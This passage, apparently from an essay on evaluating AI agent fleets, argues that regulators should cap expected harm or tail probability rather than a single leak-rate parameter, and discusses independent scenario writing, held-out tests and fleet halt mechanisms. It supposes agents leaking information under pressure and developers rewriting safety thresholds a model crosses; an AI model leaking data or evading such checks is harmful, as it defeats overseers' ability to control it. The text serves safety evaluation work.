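For the same reason, a regulator should not set one maximum value of ρ for all agents. Under a limit of 0.3, the original all-or-nothing model would fail and the randomised one would pass, although the randomised one is far worse for leaks. A limit on the expected harm, or on the tail probability for a stated fleet and a stated kind of harm, would match the danger better and be easier to defend under pressure. thezvi expects developers to rewrite a safety threshold when a model crosses it in a way that looks harmless, and if the limit were on ρ alone, they would often have a reasonable excuse to do so.

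The hardest objection to answer is that the scenarios may not include the pressure that matters. An evaluator can add scenarios after each incident, but that helps only with pressures that have already caused trouble. thezvi points out that a developer's answers to the eight pathways listed in Anthropic's report are little evidence about unlisted dangers unless the developer designed the safeguards without those eight in mind, so that they work like a held-out test.

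An evaluator can ask an independent team to write scenarios around kinds of pressure that the developer has not seen. If p, ρ and the counts by scenario are similar for the familiar and unfamiliar pressures, the evaluator has some reason to expect similar results under the next new one. If they differ widely, the evaluator should report a separate tail probability for each kind of pressure instead of a single figure for the fleet. Neither result covers a pressure that nobody has thought of, so the developer still needs limits on shared access and a way to halt the fleet, both of which must work even if the estimate is wrong.
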